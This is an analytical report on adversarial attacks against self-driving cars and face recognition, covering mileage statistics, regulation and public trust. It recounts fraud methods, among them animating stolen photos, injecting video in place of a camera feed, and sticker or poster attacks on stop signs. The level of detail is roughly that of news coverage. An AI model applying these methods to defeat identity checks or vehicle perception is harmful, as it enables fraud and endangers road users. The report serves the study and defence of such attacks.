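Crashes that injure people are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety by test driving alone. It uses a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

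If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives N miles without a death is about

exp(−λN)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must be at most 5 percent when λ equals the human rate. That requires

N ≥ ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The distance the fleet must drive to support the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

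A safe fleet can also easily fail the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is exp(−1.5), or 22 percent. The other 78 percent of the time, it would need to keep driving to pass.

Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. The paper objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure because, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* notes, RAND based its failure-free calculation on the binomial distribution, which works for small numbers.

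Kalra and Paddock thought these distances would take existing test fleets tens or hundreds of years. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Their calculation is still correct, but a large commercial fleet can now cover that distance much faster. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would cover 275 million in less than a year and a half.

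Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles does not settle the question, although it is almost exactly the required distance. People have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries instead.

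All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Waymo's data combine many versions of its software, and most of the miles come from versions no longer in use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one contributor recalls Phil Koopman's point that this assumption is normally wrong. They still find the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. They also argue that evidence from miles driven should be added to the evidence engineers already had before the car went on the road, since nobody builds a car without taking precautions.

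### Why past miles do not bound the risk from an attacker

An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly than a software update does. Write the crash rate as

crashes per mile = b + a × q

where b is the rate of ordinary crashes, a is the number of attacks the fleet meets per mile, and q is the probability that an attack causes a crash. If nobody attacked the fleet during its past miles, a was zero, and the number of crashes depended only on b. The same safety record would then be equally likely whether q were 0 or 1. More miles without an attack would improve the estimate of b and leave q completely unknown.

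In an invented example, someone puts up misleading posters on 20 streets, 100 driverless cars pass each poster every day, and one encounter in a thousand causes an injury crash, which makes two injury crashes a day. At Waymo's mileage in early 2026 and its average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its whole fleet would ordinarily have one about every two and a half to three days. The attack would therefore increase the fleet's injury crashes more than sixfold, even though it failed 99.9 percent of the time.

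Such a jump is possible because the cars share their software. Human drivers differ, so a sign that confuses one may not confuse the next. The construction zone errors show the effect of a shared weakness, since seven cars made the same kind of mistake in the same region on one day. Waymo listed the defect as present in 100 percent of the recalled vehicles.

Shared software also makes problems faster to fix. The day after the seven cars entered the construction lanes, Waymo's safety committee met and restricted freeway driving. Waymo began updating the affected cars about four weeks later and finished within two weeks. An operator that reacts this quickly can limit crashes from an attack it notices, but it can do much less about the first crashes or about an attacker who uses each pattern only once.

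Data from use could set an upper limit on q only if the fleet encountered attacks and someone counted them. If 1,000 known attacks of one kind had caused no crash, the same calculation would put q below about 0.3 percent for that kind of attack, with 95 percent confidence. No operator seems to publish such a count. The alternative is to test the cars by attacking them, but no one has published a test of an adversarial sign on a commercial driverless taxi.

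### How fraudsters have beaten face checks

More known crimes involve fooling face recognition than self-driving cars, because fooling face recognition can make criminals money. One of the largest known cases is also one of the clearest examples of an injection attack. In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai described how two people had deceived a government tax system that used face recognition to verify identities. They bought high-resolution photographs and personal details, then used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone sent the resulting video to the system in place of the camera's signal. They used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (about $76 million).

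The Hong Kong police reported a similar method in 2023. A group had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. At least 20 times, they had used AI to imitate the faces on the cards and trick face recognition programs. The police arrested six people.

Both methods attack liveness detection more than face matching, since a matcher is supposed to accept the target's own face. Neither case shows any sign that anyone calculated a perturbation. The fraudsters needed a good photograph, software to animate it and, in Shanghai, a way to bypass the camera.

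A man in New Jersey claimed unemployment benefits in California in other people's names. According to federal prosecutors, he made fake driving licences with the victims' details and photographs of himself, sometimes in a wig. He then took matching selfies and sent both to ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies. A judge sentenced him to more than six years in prison. The face matcher made no error, since the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The system failed to detect the fake licences, so a more robust matcher would have made no difference.

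In another case, the thief used the victim's own face rather than a picture. A court in Nanning, in southern China, sentenced a man to three and a half years in prison for stealing about 150,000 yuan from his former girlfriend while she slept. He unlocked her phone with her finger and lifted her eyelids to pass the face check on her payment app. Her face was real and live, and the camera was genuine, but the check did not establish whether she agreed to the payment.

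Fake faces can also deceive people directly. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about 200 million Hong Kong dollars after a video call in which, according to the police, the other participants were fakes. No face recognition system was involved, although reports often list the case with biometric fraud. The case shows how convincing fake video can be, but not whether a bank's liveness check would have stopped it.

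These cases can't show how often such fraud succeeds, because they involve only people who were caught, who may have been the careless ones. Banks rarely publish how many fakes they stop or later discover, so there is no equivalent of Waymo's crashes per million miles. To measure its risk, a bank would need the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and the losses from each. It could estimate how many succeeded only by investigating accounts that had seemed genuine.

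### Arrests after a false match

In the documented wrongful arrests, no one had attacked the face recognition software. It returned a person who looked like the suspect. That is an ordinary error, unless the system is set to always return candidates, in which case it was working as designed. The police then treated the resemblance as evidence that they had found the right person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. A face recognition search using a poor image from a shop's security camera had returned his old driving licence photograph. An investigator then showed his picture in a photo line-up to a security contractor, who had not seen the theft but had watched the video. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

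The line-up was not independent of the face match, although it seemed to confirm it. A face search finds the people in a database who look most like the person in the video. Anyone who then compares the video with a line-up is likely to choose the same lookalike because of the same resemblance. The wrong person will seem more convincing as the software gets better at finding lookalikes.

The top result of even a very accurate search is weak evidence on its own, because the culprit may not be in the database. Suppose the culprit is there in half of all searches, and the software ranks that person first in 90 percent of those. The top candidate is then the culprit in only 45 percent of all searches. A perfect algorithm would raise that to 50 percent. NIST's accuracy figures don't measure how often the culprit is missing from a police database.

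Later cases resemble the first. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. In 2025, according to the *New York Times*, police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in an indecent exposure case and held him for more than two days. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. The same year, a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, went to jail for more than five months after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition in a bank fraud case. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

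Officers could have prevented these arrests with basic police work, such as comparing the suspects' heights, asking for an alibi or checking a bank statement. In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people identified by face recognition without independent evidence. When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or a line-up that directly followed one.

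The Federation of American Scientists' count of at least nine such arrests in the United States is a minimum. It includes people only if they learn that the police used face recognition, prove the mistake and make the case public. Suspects often don't know about the search, and some may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. Nobody can turn the count into an error rate, because police forces don't publish how many searches lead to arrests.

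A rule that a match is only a lead would probably have helped all of these people. Better matching might have helped some of them, and better resistance to adversarial examples would have helped none. The rule is also the cheapest protection if someone does attack a police search one day, for example with a disguise that makes the software return a stranger. Officers who check the stranger's alibi will clear that person whether the match came from an attack or an ordinary error.

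### Whether attackers need optimised perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues had predicted this pattern in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that most work on tiny perturbations does not correspond to a real security problem. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it. Wind and lorries also knock signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Computing a subtle pattern only makes the attack harder to notice, which few attackers need.

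In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing websites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, that a commercial detector had trouble classifying. The detector used a neural network to recognise company logos. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or slightly altering the logos, and there was no sign that they had used the network's gradients. They conclude that researchers should describe the resources an attack requires and compare them with those needed for the alternatives.

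The biometric cases above support this argument, because using photographs, wigs or a sleeping victim's eyelids costs less than 3D-printing a patch designed for a specific pair of faces. The road evidence also supports it, since the man who trapped Waymo's cars in Denver used ordinary traffic cones.

But the argument is about what attackers have needed so far, and documented cases can also be lacking because few people have a motive. Few people have a reason to make cars misread signs, so the absence of such crashes may be weak evidence of how well cars resist these attacks. Motives can change, for example in a war or in a campaign against driverless taxis. A bank's losses are better evidence, because thieves have had a reason to try everything that works.

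Attacks on the two systems also differ in how easy they are to detect. A successful evasion attack on face recognition produces no match, so there is no event to investigate. A successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login, and when the customer complains, the bank may blame a stolen password. An attack on a car is harder to overlook if it causes a serious crash, because a driverless taxi records the scene with many sensors and investigators can look for a strange object. An attack that only makes the car brake unnecessarily might pass as a software fault.

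Companies and regulators then decide what becomes public. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues recount that Cruise failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA. They also read other crash descriptions and found that companies had redacted nearly all of them, some completely. A reader of a redacted description can't rule out that something unusual on the road misled the car. In the FSD investigation, NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with three deaths that came to light in federal filings in November 2026.

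Suppose victims notice half of all attacks, investigators correctly identify a tenth of those, and companies disclose a fifth of the identified ones. The public would then learn of 1 percent of attacks. With these invented figures, 100 real attacks would produce one known case on average, and there would be a more than one in three chance of no known cases. The shares should be much higher for injury crashes involving driverless taxis, so the lack of a known case is fairly strong evidence that adversarial examples have not caused many such crashes. It is weak evidence that they have not fooled many face checks at banks.

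The difficulty of each kind of attack also changes. Fraudsters began injecting video after liveness checks had made printed photographs less useful, and they will probably look for another method if banks learn to detect injected video. Thieves have not needed optimised attacks so far because a wig or an animated photograph has been enough. But some optimised attacks already work on products without inside knowledge, and AI agents can now do some of the skilled work of designing them.

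## What standards and laws require makers to show

Most users can't test whether a car or face matcher resists attacks, and a fleet's past mileage doesn't show how its cars would respond to one. Users therefore depend on what makers have shown regulators, auditors and customers. A certificate is good evidence that a product resists attacks only if it is hard to get one for a vulnerable product.

The laws and standards for face recognition and cars mostly require makers to document a process, not to pass a fixed attack test, so compliance is usually weak evidence of robustness. Suppose half of all products resist a certain attack, and certificates go to 95 percent of the resistant products and 80 percent of the fragile ones. A certified product then has a 54 percent chance of resisting the attack, hardly more than the 50 percent chance for a product picked at random. If the certifier tries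 the attack and the share of fragile products that pass falls to 20 percent, the chance rises to 83 percent.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly names adversarial examples in Article 15, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must cope with errors and faults, for example through backup systems, and resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

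Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial inputs "robustness", but Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act puts it under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults. This difference matters to buyers because a supplier can claim to meet the Act's robustness requirement without referring to attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to connect the legal and technical terms, and finds shortcomings in the provisions.

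Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Makers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested it for. A police force that buys a face search system would receive these figures, but the people it searches for might never see them.

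The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, as when police search street camera footage. The list excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as face login at a bank. The exclusion makes sense if the main worry is surveillance, but it means that Article 15 does not cover bank logins, which thieves have more reason to attack than a police search. ID.me, an identity verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

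The Act also largely excludes cars. It treats AI safety components in many regulated products as high-risk, but Article 15 does not apply directly to those in cars. Instead, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. A supplier who advertises compliance with Article 15 in December 2026 is therefore claiming to meet a duty that does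 not yet apply.

Once those standards exist, makers of remote identification systems who follow them may assess their own compliance instead of using an outside body. Such an assessment might reveal little. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A maker could truthfully answer yes even if the system failed those tests.

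### Security and safety standards for cars

Carmakers work with several overlapping documents. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the EU and many other countries. The other three in the table are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Document | What the maker has to do | Problems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Run a certified system for managing cyber risks, and assess, reduce and test the risks of each vehicle type | Cyberattacks on vehicles |
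| ISO/SAE 21434 | Rate and treat cyber risks from design to the end of support | Attacks on a car's electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Errors such as misreading a sign in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components, control the training data, test, and argue that the result is safe | Errors by AI components |

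These standards and laws require a maker to identify the risks, decide which ones matter and justify what it does about them. None of them sets a pass mark for adversarial robustness, such as a maximum attack success rate.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, but leaves a lot to their judgement. One permitted method of rating feasibility considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign could kill someone, so the harm is severe. Putting up the sticker takes a minute, but designing it takes expertise. A team following the standard could therefore rate the attack as hard if it assumes every attacker must design a new pattern, or as easy if it assumes attackers will copy a published one.

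An altered sign can also fall between safety and security standards. ISO 21448 covers perception errors but excludes cybersecurity threats, so safety engineers have to consider mud that hides part of a stop sign, while a sticker designed to have the same effect is left to security engineers. Their methods deal mainly with intrusions into a car's electronics, and the sticker involves no such intrusion. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, narrows the gap by directly addressing weaknesses of AI components, but the maker still chooses which attacks to test and which results to accept.

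A compliance document for any of these standards is therefore useful evidence that a company looks for risks and has people responsible for them. To learn whether the car stops at an altered sign, a buyer would need the risk assessment and the test results, which makers rarely publish.

### UN and US rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a global technical regulation, which each country may turn into its own law, and UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect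 before late January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of those countries object.

The rules require an audited system for managing safety, credible tests, a recorder for safety data and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The draft stated that the automated system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

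The closest thing to a pass mark is the requirement that automated driving be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This could be a demanding standard for sign attacks. A careful driver would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drove past it would fall short. But makers may choose how to apply the comparison. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for them to explain their approach but does not presume that any one approach is better. A maker could therefore compare only average crash rates and leave out altered signs entirely.

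Monitoring may also miss adversarial attacks. A separate draft on GlobalAutoRegs would require companies to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car. A sticker changes the computer's input without tampering with the computer, so a company might not count it as a reportable threat. The company would still have to report a resulting crash as a safety matter, but might not recognise the sticker as the cause.

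The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published in its legal database EUR-Lex, rely on safety management, checks of the maker's safety concept and data reported from vehicles in use. They also set parameters for the traffic scenarios that makers and authorities must consider.

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers how an automated system must drive. Congress had not settled the main questions by the summer of 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Much current federal work removes obstacles to automated vehicles. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* counts eight planned changes that would adapt ten existing safety standards to these vehicles. One proposal would drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human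 will ever drive.

NHTSA also plans to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, last issued in 2017, and will take comments until July 2027. More importantly, it wants binding requirements for "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The plan follows incidents involving construction zones and school buses. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Nothing announced so far suggests the tests will include adversarial attacks.

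### NIST's view of the available defences

One reason there are no pass marks is that even the best defences reduce accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues call an open problem. They judge that three kinds of defence have remained effective: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter the network's answer. Formal verification is hard to apply to large networks and cannot handle some kinds of network arithmetic.

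Their report gives several reasons to read a maker's test results carefully. Studies of defences routinely use different assumptions and methods, so their figures aren't comparable. Building a reliable detector for adversarial examples is as hard as building a robust classifier. Combining several types of input doesn't necessarily help, which agrees with the experiments in which heat misled networks that also had clean colour images.

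To run a network on a phone or another device with limited computing power, developers often round its weights, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. The rounding errors can grow as they pass through the network and make it easier to attack. If a maker tested the full network but sold the compressed one, its report applies to a different product. The same is true when a software update replaces the network that an auditor examined.

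Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing systems by attacking them, since this can block easy attacks and make others too much effort for many people. But they conclude that organisations may need other measures where the stakes are high. They deliberately don't recommend a level of acceptable risk. Their guidance is voluntary, so a supplier's claim to follow it doesn't mean that its system has passed a NIST test of robustness.

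### A safety case for one stop sign

A safety case can combine an imperfect classifier with other protection. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi wants to support the claim that the car will very rarely drive into crossing traffic if someone alters a stop sign. The figures below are invented.

The operator starts with a threat model, which assumes that the attacker can put stickers or a poster on a sign and practise on a similar car, but can't remove the sign, change the car's software or edit its map. The argument doesn't cover anyone who exceeds these limits.

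The test evidence comes from 30 sticker patterns, with ten approaches to each on a test track. The camera system misses the sign in 12 of the 300 runs, or 4 percent. As an independent check, the car also stops wherever its map shows a stop sign, and the map contains 99 percent of the signs in the service area. The fallback is emergency braking for crossing traffic, which fails in 10 percent of tests. If these failures are independent, the chance of driving into crossing traffic, when there is some, is

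0.04 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

That is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can choose both the pattern and the sign. Suppose ten of the 12 misses came from a single pattern, which worked every time. An attacker who found that pattern could always make the camera fail. The attacker could also choose a temporary roadworks sign that isn't on the map.

| Pattern and sign | Camera misses sign | Map lacks sign | Braking fails | Overall chance |
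|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pattern, average sign | 4% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Best pattern, average sign | 100% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average pattern, temporary sign | 4% | 100% | 10% | 1 in 250 |
| Best pattern, temporary sign | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The operator could retrain the camera system until all 30 patterns fail. The weakest step in the argument would then be the inference that other patterns will fail too. If each pattern either always works or never does, and the 30 are a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with 9.5 percent of all such patterns working. At that rate, an attacker who privately tried ten new patterns would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that worked. Repeating the tests on the same 30 patterns would not reduce this figure. Real attackers don't choose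 patterns at random, so their chance could be higher.

For permanent signs, the map makes this weakness much less dangerous, provided the map is independent of the camera. If the operator updates the map automatically from what its cars see, a sticker that hides a sign for a week could cause the software to delete that sign. A person should check before any stop sign is deleted from the map.

Monitoring after release has a similar problem. Cars could report every place where the map shows a stop sign but the camera doesn't detect one, so that staff can inspect the sign. This finds attacks where the map has already protected the car, but misses attacks on temporary signs that aren't on the map. The operator could instead look for repeated emergency braking at one junction. But if it waits for three successful emergency stops, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of failing, there is a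 27 percent chance that at least one attempt fails before the third success.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for permanent signs and weak for temporary ones. An honest operator would narrow the safety case's claim to match, or add protection, for example by having cars approach every junction in roadworks slowly enough to stop. A user who reads only that the safety case was accepted wouldn't know which the operator had done.

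### Fixed thresholds or the whole system

A fixed threshold would be easier for outsiders to use than a safety case. If every car had to stop at altered signs in at least 95 percent of a standard set of trials, buyers could compare makers, and a regulator could buy a car and repeat the test. Morrison wants objective standards so that a maker can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case gives less certainty because the maker chooses the threat model, writes the argument, and may overlook evidence against its own product.

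A threshold for one component can favour the more dangerous car. Suppose a rule allows a camera system to miss at most 5 percent of altered signs. Car A misses 20 percent but has a map with 99 percent of the signs, so it fails to stop in 0.2 percent of cases. Car B misses 4 percent and has no map, so it fails to stop in 4 percent. The rule would ban car A and allow car B, even though car B is 20 times as likely, on average, to drive past an altered sign. The ranking reverses at temporary signs, which aren't on the map. Car A is five times as likely to miss one of these, so a single figure can't describe both situations.

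A fixed test also becomes outdated as new attacks appear. A test based on the older sign attacks, which mostly failed on commercial cars, would have been fairly easy to pass and would have left out the later posters, which nearly always worked on other cars. Makers could also train their systems on the published patterns and gain little protection against new ones.

These objections apply less to a test of the complete car with attacks that the maker hasn't seen. A regulator could change the patterns every year, include temporary signs as a separate category and publish the failure rate for each category. NIST already tests face matchers on undisclosed photographs. The test would set a minimum, and the safety case would still have to cover places and attacks outside it. The UN framework would allow this, since authorities may demand demonstrations or additional tests, according to Sidley's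 account of the draft. In the United States, NHTSA could include altered signs in the driving tests it is now planning.

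## How much users trust these systems, and what changes their trust

Few passengers or bank customers will read a safety case, so their trust may come instead from their own experience, news reports, or their opinion of the company or police force that runs the system. Surveys record how people say they feel about driverless cars and face recognition, and experiments show some of what changes their minds. Almost none of this research involves adversarial examples, so most of the evidence on trust under attack is indirect.

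### Comfort with driverless cars

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, and 71 percent chose one of the two least comfortable answers when asked how they would feel about riding in a driverless car. Only 5 percent had ever ridden in one, according to Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey asked 8,567 US adults similar questions in February and March 2026, and Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that 7 percent had taken a ride. In both surveys, people who had ridden in a driverless car were much more comfortable than those who had not.

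| Survey and measure | All adults | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: extremely or very comfortable riding | 7% | 40% | 5% |
| Transportation Heartbeat: somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 25% | 72% | 21% |

The survey results are closer than they appear in the table, because only the second row includes people who are "somewhat" comfortable. Another 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose that answer, which brings Pew's total to 23 percent.

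Riders could be more comfortable with driverless taxis than non-riders even if no ride ever changed anyone's mind, because people who already like the idea are more likely to order one. In the Transportation Heartbeat figures, about 5 percent of all adults are comfortable and have ridden, and about 20 percent are comfortable and have not. About one in five comfortable people have therefore taken a ride, compared with about one in 38 of the rest. The survey would show the same gap if people's comfort never changed and comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to try a ride.

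Riders also differ from other people in ways that affect both their comfort with the cars and their opportunity to ride in them. In the same survey, 12.8 percent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 and over. The rate was 10.2 percent for men and 4.1 percent for women, and it rose steeply with education and income. The groups that rode more were also more comfortable with the cars. Experience may be the strongest predictor of comfort, as Batur and Pendyala say, but that does not show that riding makes people more comfortable.

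A company could test whether riding in a self-driving taxi makes people more comfortable with it by offering free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group. Suppose 40 percent of those offered a ride took one, and average comfort was 10 points higher in the half that received the offer. If the offer itself had no effect, the ride raised comfort by about 25 points among those who accepted. An uneventful ride would still teach them only about ordinary driving. A rider who sees a taxi stop correctly at 50 signs learns almost nothing about how it would respond to an altered one.

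About three quarters of adults want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and people who have ridden in a self-driving car want this just as much as those who haven't. Passengers in driverless taxis normally don't have that option.

The surveys can't establish that people trust self-driving cars too little, although the low level of comfort looks that way compared with Waymo's crash record. The survey questions were not about a particular company, and a person may feel uncomfortable in a self-driving car while believing that it is safer than a human driver.

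### How a video can change trust

People's trust in self-driving cars can also change without a ride in one. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, randomly assigned 75 people to four groups. Two groups watched half an hour of video of self-driving cars driving well, and the other two watched the cars make mistakes, such as moving into the wrong lane or turning into traffic. Everyone answered the same questions about trust before and after the video.

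Trust rose among people who watched a video of good driving and fell among those who watched one of bad driving. Both changes were large and statistically significant when the researchers combined the groups that saw the same video, but one of the two good-driving groups showed no clear change on its own. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so prior enthusiasm can't explain these changes, though it might explain the survey gap.

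The participants, about 70 percent of whom were students, could see each other's comments and reactions, so some of the effect may have come from other participants and not from the cars. A week later, the same people watched videos of other automated systems, including a power plant. The four groups began that session with similar levels of trust, so distrust of cars did not seem to have spread to other machines. The second session's questions were not about cars, so the study doesn't show how long the change in trust in cars lasted.

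The researchers changed people's trust by choosing which clips to show, without making any car safer or more dangerous. A manufacturer could raise trust the same way with a reel of smooth journeys, and an opponent could lower it with one widely shared clip of a car misreading a sign. Under the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, trust that changes while the system stays the same has a cause other than the system's trustworthiness. A video of a real failure can still help people calibrate their trust by teaching them something true about the car.

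### Attitudes to face recognition

Attitudes to face recognition depend heavily on who uses it and for what. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of people in England and Wales. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) covers registered US voters. *Research on Privacy Concerns and Use of Personal Information* (2026), from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, covers people's worries.

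| Place and date | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, January 2025 | 3,920 people aged 16 and over | 64% support police use, 11% oppose it |
| United States, August 2025 | 2,202 registered voters | 48% support face recognition in general, up from 42% in 2019 |
| New Zealand, March–April 2026 | 1,245 adults | 45% are concerned about police use, 47% about use in shops and 53% about bias |

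People can support the technology and still worry about it, so these figures don't show that New Zealanders trust it less than the British do. In the New Zealand survey, 62 percent supported more use of surveillance technology to reduce theft from businesses, and 47 percent worried about face recognition in shops. Concern about face recognition in New Zealand had risen by 4 to 6 percentage points in a year on all three questions, while support in the United States grew between 2019 and 2025.

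In 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed about 6,500 people in China, Germany, the UK and the United States about face recognition. Acceptance was highest in China, at 67 percent, and lowest in Germany, at 38 percent, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reports that the belief that face recognition improves security was a particularly strong predictor of acceptance in all four countries. Age and other personal characteristics mattered less than such beliefs.

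Airport surveys show how many people use biometrics as well as what they think of them. *90% Asia-Pacific Passengers Satisfied With Air Travel* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports results from the 2026 passenger survey by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. In that survey, 58 percent of travellers had used biometrics at an airport in the past year, and 87 percent of users were satisfied. A year earlier, IATA (2025) reported that 50 percent had used biometrics and 74 percent were willing to. Europeans were the most cautious about travel technology, according to *Europeans 'most cautious' about travel technology, IATA survey finds* (Euronews, 2026).

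Travellers who use a face recognition gate rely on it, but they don't necessarily trust it. They may choose it because its queue is shorter, and those who say they are satisfied may only mean that it opened quickly. Honest travellers cannot tell from using a gate whether it accepts printed masks, because their experience would be the same either way.

The Home Office survey comes closest to asking about attacks. When people chose their concerns from a list, 68 percent selected misuse or hacking, 49 percent selected the false identification of suspects, and only 19 percent selected unreliable or inaccurate technology. Many people therefore seem to separate how well a system works from what someone might do to it, much as researchers separate ordinary accuracy from resistance to attack. But the survey combined misuse and hacking in one answer, so the 68 percent includes people who fear the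 police as well as people who fear criminals.

Trust in the operator also made a large difference. Support for police use of the same technology was 81 percent among people who trust the police completely and 30 percent among those who do not trust them at all. A more robust matcher would probably do little to persuade people who distrust the police, and news of a successful attack might not worry those who trust them completely.

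### Two simulated cyberattacks

Two driving simulator studies at Coventry University in England measured how trust changes during a cyberattack. The more recent one, *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026), put 50 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless taxi. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes through a virtual Coventry, in varying order. One ride was normal. In another, the car changed its route without telling the passenger. In the third, the tablet that controlled the trip froze and showed a demand for payment to continue.

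After each ride, the passengers rated several statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers.

| Average rating | Normal ride | Covert route change | Ransomware message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

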